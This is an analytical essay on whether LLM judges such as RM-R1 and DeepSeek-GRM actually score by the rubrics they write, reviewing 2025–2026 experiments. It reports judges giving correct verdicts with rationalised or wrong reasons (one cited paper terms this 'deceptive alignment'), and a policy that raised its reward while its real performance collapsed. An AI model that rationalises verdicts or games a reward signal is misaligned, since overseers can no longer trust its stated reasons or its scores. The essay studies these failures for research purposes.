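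RM-R1's training starts with distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate text from stronger ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for slightly under 9,000 comparisons and picked the wrong answer in about a quarter of them, mostly on harder chat questions. The developers gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty judgment with the correct verdict and had it write a corrected version. So RM-R1 learned a sizeable share of its rubrics for difficult chat questions from text that o3 wrote after being given the correct verdict.

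Chen and colleagues then train the distilled judge with reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 otherwise. They also tried a reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference because the judge already followed the format. Their KL coefficient is 0.001, compared with DeepSeek-GRM's 0.08. The two set-ups may scale rewards differently, but the KL penalty probably does much less here to keep the rubrics from changing during training.

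They also give a formal argument for reinforcement learning on verdicts. In it, a judge can rely on a trivial cue, such as length, or a robust one, such as whether the advice is right. If the judge learns only from its successful judgments, the two cues will usually have agreed in its training data, so training does little to favor the robust one. In reinforcement learning, the judge also learns from its failures, where the cues disagree more often, and is penalized for following the wrong one. In the terms used above, relying on length lowers a(c) on questions where the cues disagree.

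This is a fair argument, but it holds only if the training data includes pairs in which the trivial cue fails. While cleaning their data, the developers found that in one source, which made up roughly 30% of a popular preference dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a particular formatting marker and the preferred answers didn't. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, regardless of its rubric. The developers removed that source, but subtler cues of the same kind could easily remain in any large dataset.

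#### What the rubrics added

The developers trained several versions of the 32-billion-parameter judge and tested them on RewardBench.

| Version | Average | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.8 | 74.3 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| The same, with rubrics | 90.1 | 82.5 | 94.2 |
| The same, with question sorting | 90.8 | 82.6 | 96.3 |
| The same, with distillation (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 83.1 | 95.2 |

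Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and asking for rubrics adds 0.6. The hard chat section has 456 comparisons, so its one-point gain from rubrics is about five comparisons. Sorting adds 0.7, mostly on reasoning questions, where it makes the judge solve the problem instead of writing a rubric.

This comparison is cleaner than DeepSeek's because it's clear that the judge without rubrics was trained by reinforcement learning with its own prompt. That judge still compared the answers in writing before choosing. Adding a rubric to a written comparison seems to help only slightly on this benchmark, so a verdict-only reward gives the judge little incentive to write one. But the average gain doesn't show how much good rubrics differ from bad ones, since a few harmful rubrics could cancel the gains from a few excellent ones. The last step, from the versions without distillation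 to the full RM-R1, is a less clean comparison because only the versions without distillation trained with a formatting reward.

RewardBench may also be a poor test of the benefit. Chen and colleagues trained another version to output only the winner, with no reasoning, and it scored 90.9 there, almost as high as RM-R1's 91.4. The gap was wider on RMB (65.9 against 73.0) and on RM-Bench (75.4 against 79.1), which tests for subtle errors and bias towards style. Written reasoning helps on those two, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the rubrics, since the step-by-step comparison covers only RewardBench.

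#### The sickle-cell example

To illustrate the effect of distillation, Chen and colleagues show how two 14-billion-parameter judges compare the same two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms. Answer B introduces the disease, explains seven symptoms, and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. Answer B is labeled as the better one.

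The cold-start judge, which skipped distillation, weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, and clarity and organization at 30%. Its evaluation treated A's wide range of symptoms as a strength and B's explanation as possibly unnecessary, and it chose A. The distilled judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. Its criticism of A was that some of the symptoms, such as vision loss, were not typical of the disease, and it chose B.

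The distilled rubric is better because it includes accuracy, which a medical answer needs and the cold-start rubric omits. But it isn't very specific. Although the descriptions of its criteria mention sickle-cell disease, the criteria themselves (accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity and helpfulness) would apply equally well to a question about tax law. The specifics are in the critique, and some of them are doubtful. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, and swelling of the hands and feet, which A lists and B omits, is a classic early sign. A reward based only on the final verdict would still give this critique full credit.

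Chen and colleagues conclude that RM-R1 faithfully follows its rubrics, but they base this on case studies like this one. Nobody tested whether the cold-start judge would choose B if given the distilled rubric. The example is equally consistent with the distilled judge being better at identifying good medical answers, in which case it would have chosen B under either rubric. Chen and colleagues also suggest that weaker models trained by reinforcement learning alone often fail to discover good rubrics. That seems plausible, since GRPO can only reinforce rubrics that the model already sometimes writes.

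### What happens to the written reasons

Several experiments have measured how verdict-only training affects the reasons a judge gives. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with comparisons that human experts had explained. The researchers split each explanation into separate points and asked judges to list their reasons before giving a verdict. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the human points, using each reason at most once. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of human points that its reasons match.

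In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick the answer that people preferred. The experts had made four points, including that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game. o3 found three of these points, while o3-mini found none and instead cited the winner's emoji and its labelling of the advertisements as under 100 characters.

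Rewarding only the final verdict made judges more like o3-mini. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The judge also cited less concrete evidence and relied more on general claims, such as that one answer was more detailed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. They call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the simpler explanation is that checking evidence takes effort and training didn't reward it.

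The drop in consistency is modest, and a judge could have valid reasons that the experts didn't mention, but the jump in one-sided praise is harder to explain away.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the decisive points of a reference explanation. These are the results for a judge built on Qwen3-14B, tested on HelpSteer3, a set of expert-labelled comparisons.

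| Training | Correct verdicts | Share of those with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons (R-Align) | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training only on the verdict made the verdicts slightly better but the reasons clearly worse. This did not always happen, since in the 8-billion-parameter version wrong reasons fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3, though they rose slightly on two other benchmarks. The results mostly agree with the STEP-GRM experiment, in which outcome-only training made the final choices more accurate but the verdicts on individual criteria less accurate.

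Lai and colleagues also tested two finished RM-R1 judges with 32 billion parameters. On HelpSteer3, the version that learned from Claude's and o3's judgments gave wrong reasons for 32.9% of its correct verdicts. The version that started from a DeepSeek reasoning model and went straight to reinforcement learning did so for 50.7%. Distillation may have taught the first judge to give better reasons, but the two also started from different models. Both figures make it hard to believe that RM-R1 reliably judges by sound criteria.

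Bad reasons seem to matter when the judge trains another model. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3. RRM-32B had a wrong-reason rate of 59.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B earned ever higher rewards as its actual performance collapsed.

### Do the rubrics themselves become generic?

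These experiments measured reasons, which are not quite criteria. "Answer B is more detailed" is a finding about an answer, whereas "a good answer is detailed" is a standard. A judge's findings could become vaguer while its rubrics stay the same, particularly if the KL penalty preserves them. No published experiment seems to have tracked whether a judge rewarded only for its verdicts writes more generic rubrics as training proceeds. RM-R1's published training curves show only judgment length and reward. I infer that rubrics may become more generic because the derivation shows that it could happen and the decline in reasons makes it more likely.

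The nearest direct measurement comes from a different design. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to alternate between answering questions and writing rubrics, while a separate, frozen judge did the scoring. A rubric earned reward for widening the gap between the judge's scores for two answers without changing their order. The researchers counted criteria of at most 40 characters as "label-only". Their method, RACE, switches between the two tasks when the scores stop distinguishing answers. Under RACE, the label-only share fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share of criteria containing concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. Under an older method that switches on a fixed schedule, the label-only share fell from 9% to 4% and then rose to 5%, 10% and 12% over five successive checkpoints.

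Length is a crude measure of how specific a criterion is. "Blames the smell on underfeeding" has 32 characters and is very specific, while "Response is helpful, clear, accurate and well organised" has 55 and could apply to any response. More importantly, the incentive here is different because the judge is frozen, so a rubric can earn a higher reward only by changing the judge's scores. The same applies to some extent when developers train a rubric writer and a judge in turn, as in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). RACE's improvement therefore isn't evidence that a verdict-only judge's rubrics improve too.

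Researchers could test fairly easily whether a judge's rubrics turn into boilerplate during training. They could save copies of the judge at several points, collect the rubrics each copy writes, and ask a reader to match rubrics to questions. If matching got harder for later copies, the rubrics would be becoming less specific to their questions.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

The obvious remedy is to reward the reasons as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict gets no reward however good its reasons are. The score depends on how many of the experts' points the judge finds and how early it lists them. If the experts made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4,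 or about 0.16.

This changes the expected reward to a(c) × q(c), where q(c) is the average score for the reasons when the verdict is correct. Even if the criteria have no effect on the verdict, the judge now gains by writing criteria that lead to higher-scoring reasons.

In the experiment, rationale consistency rose to 37.2%, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Compared with verdict-only training of the same 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy also rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. A policy trained with the new judge did better at creative writing, scoring 69.1% against 62.0%. The gain in consistency carried over less well to the creative-writing comparisons, where the judge's consistency was 25.3%, compared with 23.9% for the untrained model.

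Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Neither good reasons nor a correct verdict guarantees the other, so the hybrid reward works by requiring both.

R-Align uses a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and another model accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise. Policies trained with its 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the verdict-only judge. At 8 billion parameters, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Using the original 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, with no further training, gave 58.1, so verdict-only training apparently made that judge slightly less effective for training policies.

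The reference explanations are a weak point. For training data with labels but no explanations, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference after seeing the correct verdict, which is the after-the-fact reasoning R-Align is supposed to discourage. Gemini 3 Pro also did the checking in the benchmark. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, but its reasons were compared with explanations it had written itself.

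Sun and colleagues score the judge's reasons without references. They treat the reasons as a "decision certificate", an argument that should support the verdict, and score it on soundness, coverage and decision support. Soundness is whether the cited evidence and the inferences hold up. Coverage is whether the judge dealt with the important differences between the answers, which a separate model lists without seeing the judgment. Decision support is whether the verified findings are enough to settle the verdict.

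Decision support assumes that the response the judge prefers loses on every criterion the judge left out. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose the judge shows that A wins on correctness and instructions and B wins on completeness, but doesn't mention clarity. The method gives clarity to B, so A's margin is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20, and the verdict for A stands. If the judge had only shown that A was more correct, the worst-case margin would be −0.40, and the evidence would not be enough to support a verdict for A.

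The overall quality score is the geometric mean of the three parts, so a very low score on one greatly lowers the total. Sun and colleagues use it to rank sampled judgments, with every correct verdict above every wrong one. When all the sampled judgments of a comparison are correct, they train the judge to prefer the best-argued one to the worst, provided the gap is large enough. A verdict-only reward provides no training signal for such a set. A judge built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.2 on RM-Bench and 52.0 on JudgeBench with this method, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 when trained on verdicts from the same data. The JudgeBench figures count a comparison only if the judge is right with the answers in both orders. Conclusions that don't follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3% of reasons, and unsupported claims that one answer was more correct fell from 35.0% to 25.1%.

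In *EnGRICH* (2026), a frozen model checks a critique against a list of key points with the final choice removed, so the choice can't influence the check. Kan and colleagues fix the rubric during reinforcement learning and reward the image judge for the score gap it gives on each criterion. They argue that a reward for the final preference can treat careful and careless scoring alike. Their method improves how the judge applies a rubric but gives it no practice in writing one. *C2* (2026) has the judge decide whether a supplied rubric is helpful or misleading before using it.

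None of these rewards directly checks whether the judge used its own criteria to decide. Decision certificates come closest, but their criteria and weights are fixed in advance, so the method provides little evidence about rubrics that a judge writes itself. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that the reasons reflect how the model decides. A judge could choose on impression, then earn a high score by writing a sound and complete case for its choice.

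## Whether the score follows from the criteria the judge wrote

The easiest way to test whether a judge's criteria constrain its verdict is to read a complete judgment and check whether the score fits the criteria, weights and critique above it. This requires no retraining or second rubric. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek printed several of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments in full, and not all of the scores fit.

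### The cryptocurrency judgment

In one printed case, a user asks a chatbot for five obscure cryptocurrencies costing less than a dollar, with real-time prices. The chatbot gives a list, and the user complains that the prices are wrong. Response 1 admits that it has no access to live prices and explains how to find and analyse suitable coins. Response 2 apologises and gives a new list of prices. The preference label favours Response 2.

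DeepSeek-GRM wrote six criteria with weights adding up to 100%. Its critique names the criteria on which each answer does well or badly, but doesn't give marks for each criterion. The table below gives an answer the full weight of each criterion it meets according to the critique, and zero for the others.

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate real-time prices | 30 | 0 | 30 |
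| Guidance on analysis | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Updated table | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Clarity and structure | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Warning about risk | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reliable sources of data | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 65 |
| Judge's score out of 10 | | 7 | 5 |

Response 2 is ten points ahead in the tally but two points behind in the judge's verdict. Neither the judge nor Liu and colleagues calculated this tally, which is crude because it allows no partial credit.

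The judge's scores could follow from its criteria if each criterion received a graded mark. Suppose both answers get 8 out of 10 for risk and for sources. Response 1 gets 10 for guidance and clarity, while Response 2 gets 2. For the prices and the table, Response 1 gets 4 and Response 2 gets 6. The weighted averages are then 6.9 for Response 1 and 5.0 for Response 2, which round to the judge's actual scores.

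But this is somewhat strained. Even if Response 1 leads by the full 10 points on guidance and clarity, and the answers tie on risk and sources, Response 1 can win by two points only if Response 2's average lead on prices and the table is at most about 3.3 points out of 10. The judge wrote that Response 2 did well on prices and the table and that Response 1 was lacking there, which doesn't sound like a narrow lead. The judge may also have counted the four general criteria in its prompt, which have no weights.

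Liu and colleagues blame the judge's inability to check live prices, and add that its weights may have been unbalanced. Neither explanation fits very well. The judge gave Response 2 credit for the prices even though it couldn't check them. Both that credit and the weights should have helped Response 2, which is the better answer according to the label. By that standard, the judge made its mistake in the last step, when it turned its findings into a score.

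The score may be better than the critique. Response 2's new prices were probably made up, and an investor is better off with a chatbot that says it has no live data. If the judge preferred Response 1 because it was honest, the rubric leaves out the real reason, since none of the six criteria mentions honesty. Computing the score from the criteria with a formula would have made it match the critique and the label, but it would also have rewarded prices that were probably invented.

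### The Tribonacci judgments

Another printed case contains three judgments of the same two answers. The task is to write a JavaScript function for the Tribonacci sequence, where each odd-numbered term after the first is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. Response 2's code is correct. Response 1's code adds an extra number to this sum, so its third term is 11 instead of 8.

In all three runs, the judge wrote four specific criteria and gave correctness a weight of 40%. In the second run, it gave the scores directly after the critique. In the other two, it scored the answers on the prompt's general criteria (instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance) instead of its own specific ones.

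| Run | General marks, correct code | Score | General marks, faulty code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 8, 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| 2 | None | 9 | None | 5 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 9, 10 | 10 | 8, 6, 8, 8 | 7 |

The scores in the first and third runs are close to unweighted averages of the general marks. These averages are 8 for both answers in the first run, and 9.75 and 7.5 in the third. The 40% weight on correctness has no visible effect. In the third run, the judge found that the faulty code failed on correctness but still gave it 8 for following instructions.

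The judge's scoring was consistent with its prompt, which invites it to refer to the general criteria. The prompt then asks for an overall score based on "them", but doesn't make clear whether that means the general criteria, the specific ones or both. Still, the specific weights don't explain the score in two runs out of three.

The switch didn't change the winner in the third run, where the correct code was ahead on every general criterion. It could have changed the size of the gap, which matters because DeepSeek's voting adds up the scores. Here the correct code won 27 to 20. The tie in the first run came instead from the judge's wrong conclusion that both programs contained an error, and equal scores do follow from that conclusion.

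DeepSeek's meta reward model rated the first run at −15.8 and the other two at 1.3 and 1.7, so its highest rating went to a run that had switched criteria. This is unsurprising because the model was trained to predict whether verdicts are correct.

In a third printed case, the scores follow more closely from the criteria. The judge compared two reviews for a neuroscience exam and gave 30% of the weight to the depth of their analogies. It wrote that Response 1's metaphors could be more creative, praised Response 2's, and scored the responses 8 and 9. The critique supports that order, though it would have supported 7 and 9 equally well. Liu and colleagues chose all these cases to illustrate particular points, so the cases can't show how often scores fail to follow from the criteria.

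### DeepSeek's analysis of its judge's mistakes

Liu and colleagues also took ten wrong judgments at random from each benchmark and sorted them by cause. The principles were right in most of them, and the usual problem was that the judge couldn't apply them, because the answers were too complex or judging them required expert knowledge or skills such as counting. The weights sometimes led to the wrong result. In a few cases, the person doing the sorting disagreed with the benchmark's label.

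Another of their experiments supports this diagnosis. On comparisons where one answer is verifiably right, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 91.6% when the researchers gave it the correct answer as a reference. Because the reference helped so much, the model's criteria were probably not what had limited its accuracy.

These failures mostly concern whether the findings are true, because a score can follow from a mistaken critique, as in the first Tribonacci run. The analysis also leaves out correct verdicts that don't follow from the criteria. DeepSeek's training gives such verdicts full reward, so they may well be common.

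An AI judge can also name a student's key error and still give too many points, as in two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares expert and AI grading of students' mathematical work. The experts insisted on the milestones in the rubric, while the judge was lenient when the approach looked plausible or the final answer was right. Such a critique would help the student, but the score would be a poor training signal.

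### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried to measure how closely verdicts follow criteria across many judgments. They had four models judge answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests. In a single pass, the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each should count in that domain, and gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. The researchers then fitted this equation to the results:

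o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, the f's are the scores on the five criteria, the β's are the weights that best fit the data, and ε is the part of the verdict that the equation can't predict. The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever version fit better.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
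|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained variation as implicit bias from outside the rubric. That seems too harsh, because the judges were told to weigh the criteria according to the domain, but the equation uses one set of weights for every question. A judge that put correctness first for code and style first for poems would leave a lot of variation unexplained, even if it followed its own weights exactly. Feuer and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which adds noise.

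However, changes in how the judges weight the criteria may not explain much of this variation. The researchers found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If the five scores also move together within individual judgments, almost any weighting gives the same result, and the verdicts must depend partly on something other than the scores. The judges here are old models and the researchers supplied the criteria, so a current judge with its own rubric could do much better or worse. But it is hard to believe that a judge was combining its scores sensibly when they leave 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

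### Rubrics that don't settle the winner

Sometimes no verdict follows from the criteria because the rubric is incomplete. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Answer B picks one option in at most 12 words. A meets two of the four criteria, and B meets the other two. If A's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. Without weights, the rubric gives a judge no basis for choosing. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when a judge chooses anyway without stating the extra assumption.

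The benchmark TradeoffBench includes a test that gives the judge the result on each of five criteria, so it doesn't have to read the answers. The judge must also follow a rule that an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must declare the comparison undetermined. The rule explicitly forbids weights, priorities and majority votes.

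Without step-by-step reasoning, six open-weight models got every clear win and exact tie right. But on 1,345 conflicts they still named a winner, 9% of the time for the best model and 81% for the worst. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B to see which choices depended on position. In 577 cases, a model chose the same underlying answer both times, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria, so the models were taking a majority vote, which their instructions forbade.

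Reasoning nearly eliminates the problem when the rule is explicit. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helps less when the rubric doesn't say how to weigh conflicting criteria. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compared the text of real answer pairs from the benchmark with no rule for resolving conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments. It had recorded a conflict between the criteria in all 176, but in 119 of them it never stated why one criterion should outweigh another. With the strict rule, it named no winner in any of the 400.

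DeepSeek-GRM's weights should prevent silent value completion, because the judge sets the trade-off before giving a verdict. This works only if the judge then uses the weights to score. In the cryptocurrency case, the judge declared a trade-off and then apparently scored against it. This is arguably worse than declaring none, because a reader would think the rubric had settled the question. The four general criteria have no weights, so when one answer is better on some of them and another is better on others, the judge has to resolve the conflict in some unstated way.

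Pan and colleagues also found verdicts that followed from doubtful findings. They took 23 pairs of answers from MultiPref, a collection of human judgments. For each pair, four people agreed on how the answers compared in helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and neither answer was best overall. The judges had to assess the three criteria themselves and apply the strict rule, so they should have declined to choose. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. All of these verdicts matched the judge's own findings, but the judge hadn't found the conflict that the four people had seen.

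The judges may have read the answers differently, or they may have leaned towards one answer and adjusted their findings until it won outright. The written judgments would look the same in both cases.

### Findings that depend on the other criteria

A judge's finding on a criterion may not follow from that criterion, even if the verdict follows from the findings. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this by having a judge assess an answer against each criterion twice, once alone and once with the rest of the rubric. The finding should be the same both times, since the answer and the criterion don't change.

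Alibaba's Qwen3-32B changed its finding on about 11% of criteria in medical conversations from HealthBench, and kept all its findings the same in only 36% of the conversations. These figures are compatible because the researchers used up to ten criteria per conversation. If each finding had an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten would do so about 30% of the time. Random variation can't account for most of the changes, since repeated judgments agreed at least 98% of the time.

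Shuffling the criteria changed about 10% of Qwen3-32B's findings on the medical conversations, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations changed about 11%. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions marked from 0 to 4, the figures were 26% and 27%. The average difference between marks given when criteria were judged alone and when they were judged together also grew with the size of the rubric, from 0.20 with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

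In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. When it graded factual support on its own, it gave 3 out of 5 because the answer was accurate but cited no source. When it graded three criteria together, it gave factual support 2, on the grounds that the answer offered no evidence at all. Its mark for comprehension rose from 3 to 4, so the total was 10 both times. Both totals followed from the marks, but the marks had changed for no good reason.

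Some influence between criteria may be healthy. A judge that has found that Answer B misses the cause of the sourdough smell is right to look more critically at that answer's advice. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate useful context from harmful interference, and that judging a criterion alone doesn't always produce the right finding. But it's hard to defend findings that change because the list was shuffled or because criteria meant for another conversation were added.

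Training judges to assess each criterion in a full list as they would assess it alone reduced the interference. The share of ResearchQA answers for which Qwen3-8B gave fully matching marks rose from 22% to 59%. The problem probably applies to DeepSeek-GRM as well, since it discusses all its criteria in one pass. A judge that writes its own rubric also chooses which criteria appear together, so an irrelevant criterion could do harm even if it has a tiny weight.

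### Does the explanation support the verdict?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether a judge's critique supports its verdict. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, first assessed medical and scientific answers against ready-made rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B then read each answer, criterion, critique and verdict, and had to reject critiques that were too vague or that contradicted the verdict.

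True-or-false verdicts matched their critiques better than scores from 0 to 10 did in seven of eight settings. That makes sense, because one missing requirement justifies "false", while a critique seldom makes clear why a score should be 6 rather than 7. DeepSeek-GRM gives scores from 1 to 10, so they probably match its critiques only loosely. Judging all the criteria in one call also made the smaller judge's critiques and verdicts much less consistent, but results for the larger judge were mixed.

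The most revealing comparison varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. The critique was more consistent with the verdict when it came afterwards, again in seven of eight settings. So the critique was more convincing when it could not have influenced the verdict.

The judges that gave their verdicts first also had the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings, and policies trained on their verdicts usually did best. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. If so, a critique written first does influence the verdict, but makes it worse, and a judge whose critique doesn't influence its verdict would still do better in an audit of consistency.

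An audit like this doesn't establish whether the explanation is true. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models decide whether programs met their requirements, and designed an audit in which GPT-4o checks only whether the explanation agrees with the verdict. The models often rejected correct programs. Of the 4,190 explanations for these rejections that Jin and Chen sorted, about 48% cited a logical error and 14% cited a requirement that the task had never included. Citing an error is consistent with rejecting a program, even though these programs had no errors. Jin and Chen therefore designed a separate check of whether the explanations for faulty programs describe the actual fault.

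They also found that asking for an explanation can change the verdict even when the verdict comes first. In one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation after the verdict. Something about the request itself made the model stricter, since it hadn't yet written the explanation when it gave its verdict.

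### Why a consistent judgment proves little

If a judge chose brevity as a criterion to suit the short sourdough answer, its judgment would still be coherent from step to step. Language models are good at writing coherent text, whether they derive the score from the criteria or choose criteria to fit a score.

A consistent judgment can be weak evidence that the judge followed its criteria. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that judges guided by their criteria write consistent judgments 95% of the time, and judges that rationalise do so 90% of the time. A consistent judgment then multiplies the odds that the judge followed its criteria by 95/90, or about 1.06, while an inconsistent one halves them (5/10). If rationalised judgments are consistent more often, as the results for verdicts written first suggest they could be, then a consistent judgment is slight evidence that the judge did not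 follow its criteria.

Mismatches between the score and the criteria are therefore worth looking for. The cryptocurrency judgment gives fairly good reason to doubt that DeepSeek-GRM always scores by the weights it gives its criteria, and the neuroscience judgment is very weak evidence that it does. To find out, someone would have to give the judge different criteria for the same answers and see whether the score changes.

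## Whether changing the criteria changes the verdict

If an experimenter changes the criteria but keeps the question and the answers fixed, any difference in the verdict must come from the criteria or from chance.

A careful experimenter also reruns the judge with the old criteria to measure how often verdicts change by chance. If 25% of verdicts change with new criteria and 10% change on a rerun with the old ones, the new criteria account for roughly 15 percentage points. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning is another useful control, since phrasing alone affects some judges' verdicts.

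The new criteria must also favour a different answer. In the sourdough example, a criterion requiring the history of bread does this, but "gives advice that saves the starter" doesn't, because the short answer is better on that criterion too. A judge given the second criterion would not be wrong to keep its verdict.

Many experiments don't control which answer the new criteria favour, and report only accuracy. That can hide a lot. If new criteria turn 40 correct verdicts wrong and 40 wrong verdicts correct, accuracy stays the same although 80 verdicts have changed. (There is also a mirror image of the test: Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, edit the answers and watch the rubric scores, which tells them more about the rubrics than about the judge.)

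### DeepSeek's experiments

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help ordinary language models judge answers. They used Chat Hard, the hard chat section of RewardBench, and IFEval, a part of PPE about following explicit instructions. GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers four times for each comparison. They kept the principles from runs whose scores agreed with the correct label as the "filtered principles." They later repeated the experiment with principles that DeepSeek-GRM wrote.

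| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered, from GPT-4o | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | From DeepSeek-GRM | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Filtered, from GPT-4o | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Filtered, from GPT-4o | 77.0 | 58.5 |

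GPT-4o's own principles made almost no difference. The filtered principles raised its Chat Hard score by 1.7 points to 77.8, or about eight more correct answers out of 456 comparisons. But the filter used the correct labels for those same comparisons, so the filtered principles carry information about the right answers. A developer wouldn't have those labels for new questions, and so couldn't reach 77.8 this way.

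Given that advantage, the gain is surprisingly small. If GPT-4o's principles fully determined its verdicts, accuracy with filtered principles would equal the share of comparisons that GPT-4o got right at least once in four tries. For that share to be only 77.8%, its four sets of principles must nearly always have led to the same verdict. If the principles did not fully determine the verdicts, the same principles could lead to a correct verdict in one run and a wrong one in the next. Either way, choosing among GPT-4o's own principles gave the researchers little control over its verdicts.

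Gemma gained much more on Chat Hard, 8.9 points or about 41 comparisons. But its filtered principles came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so both the source of the principles and the filtering changed at once. Gemma also gained 4.9 points from its own unfiltered principles, though these didn't help on IFEval.

DeepSeek-GRM's principles helped GPT-4o slightly more than the filtered ones did, without anyone using the test labels to select them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the principles transfer to other models. The principles may well be better, but if DeepSeek-GRM chooses criteria to fit an answer it already prefers, GPT-4o also receives a hint about which answer that is. With these principles, GPT-4o's accuracy on Chat Hard was within 0.2 points of DeepSeek-GRM's. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by hiding the answers from DeepSeek-GRM while it wrote the principles.

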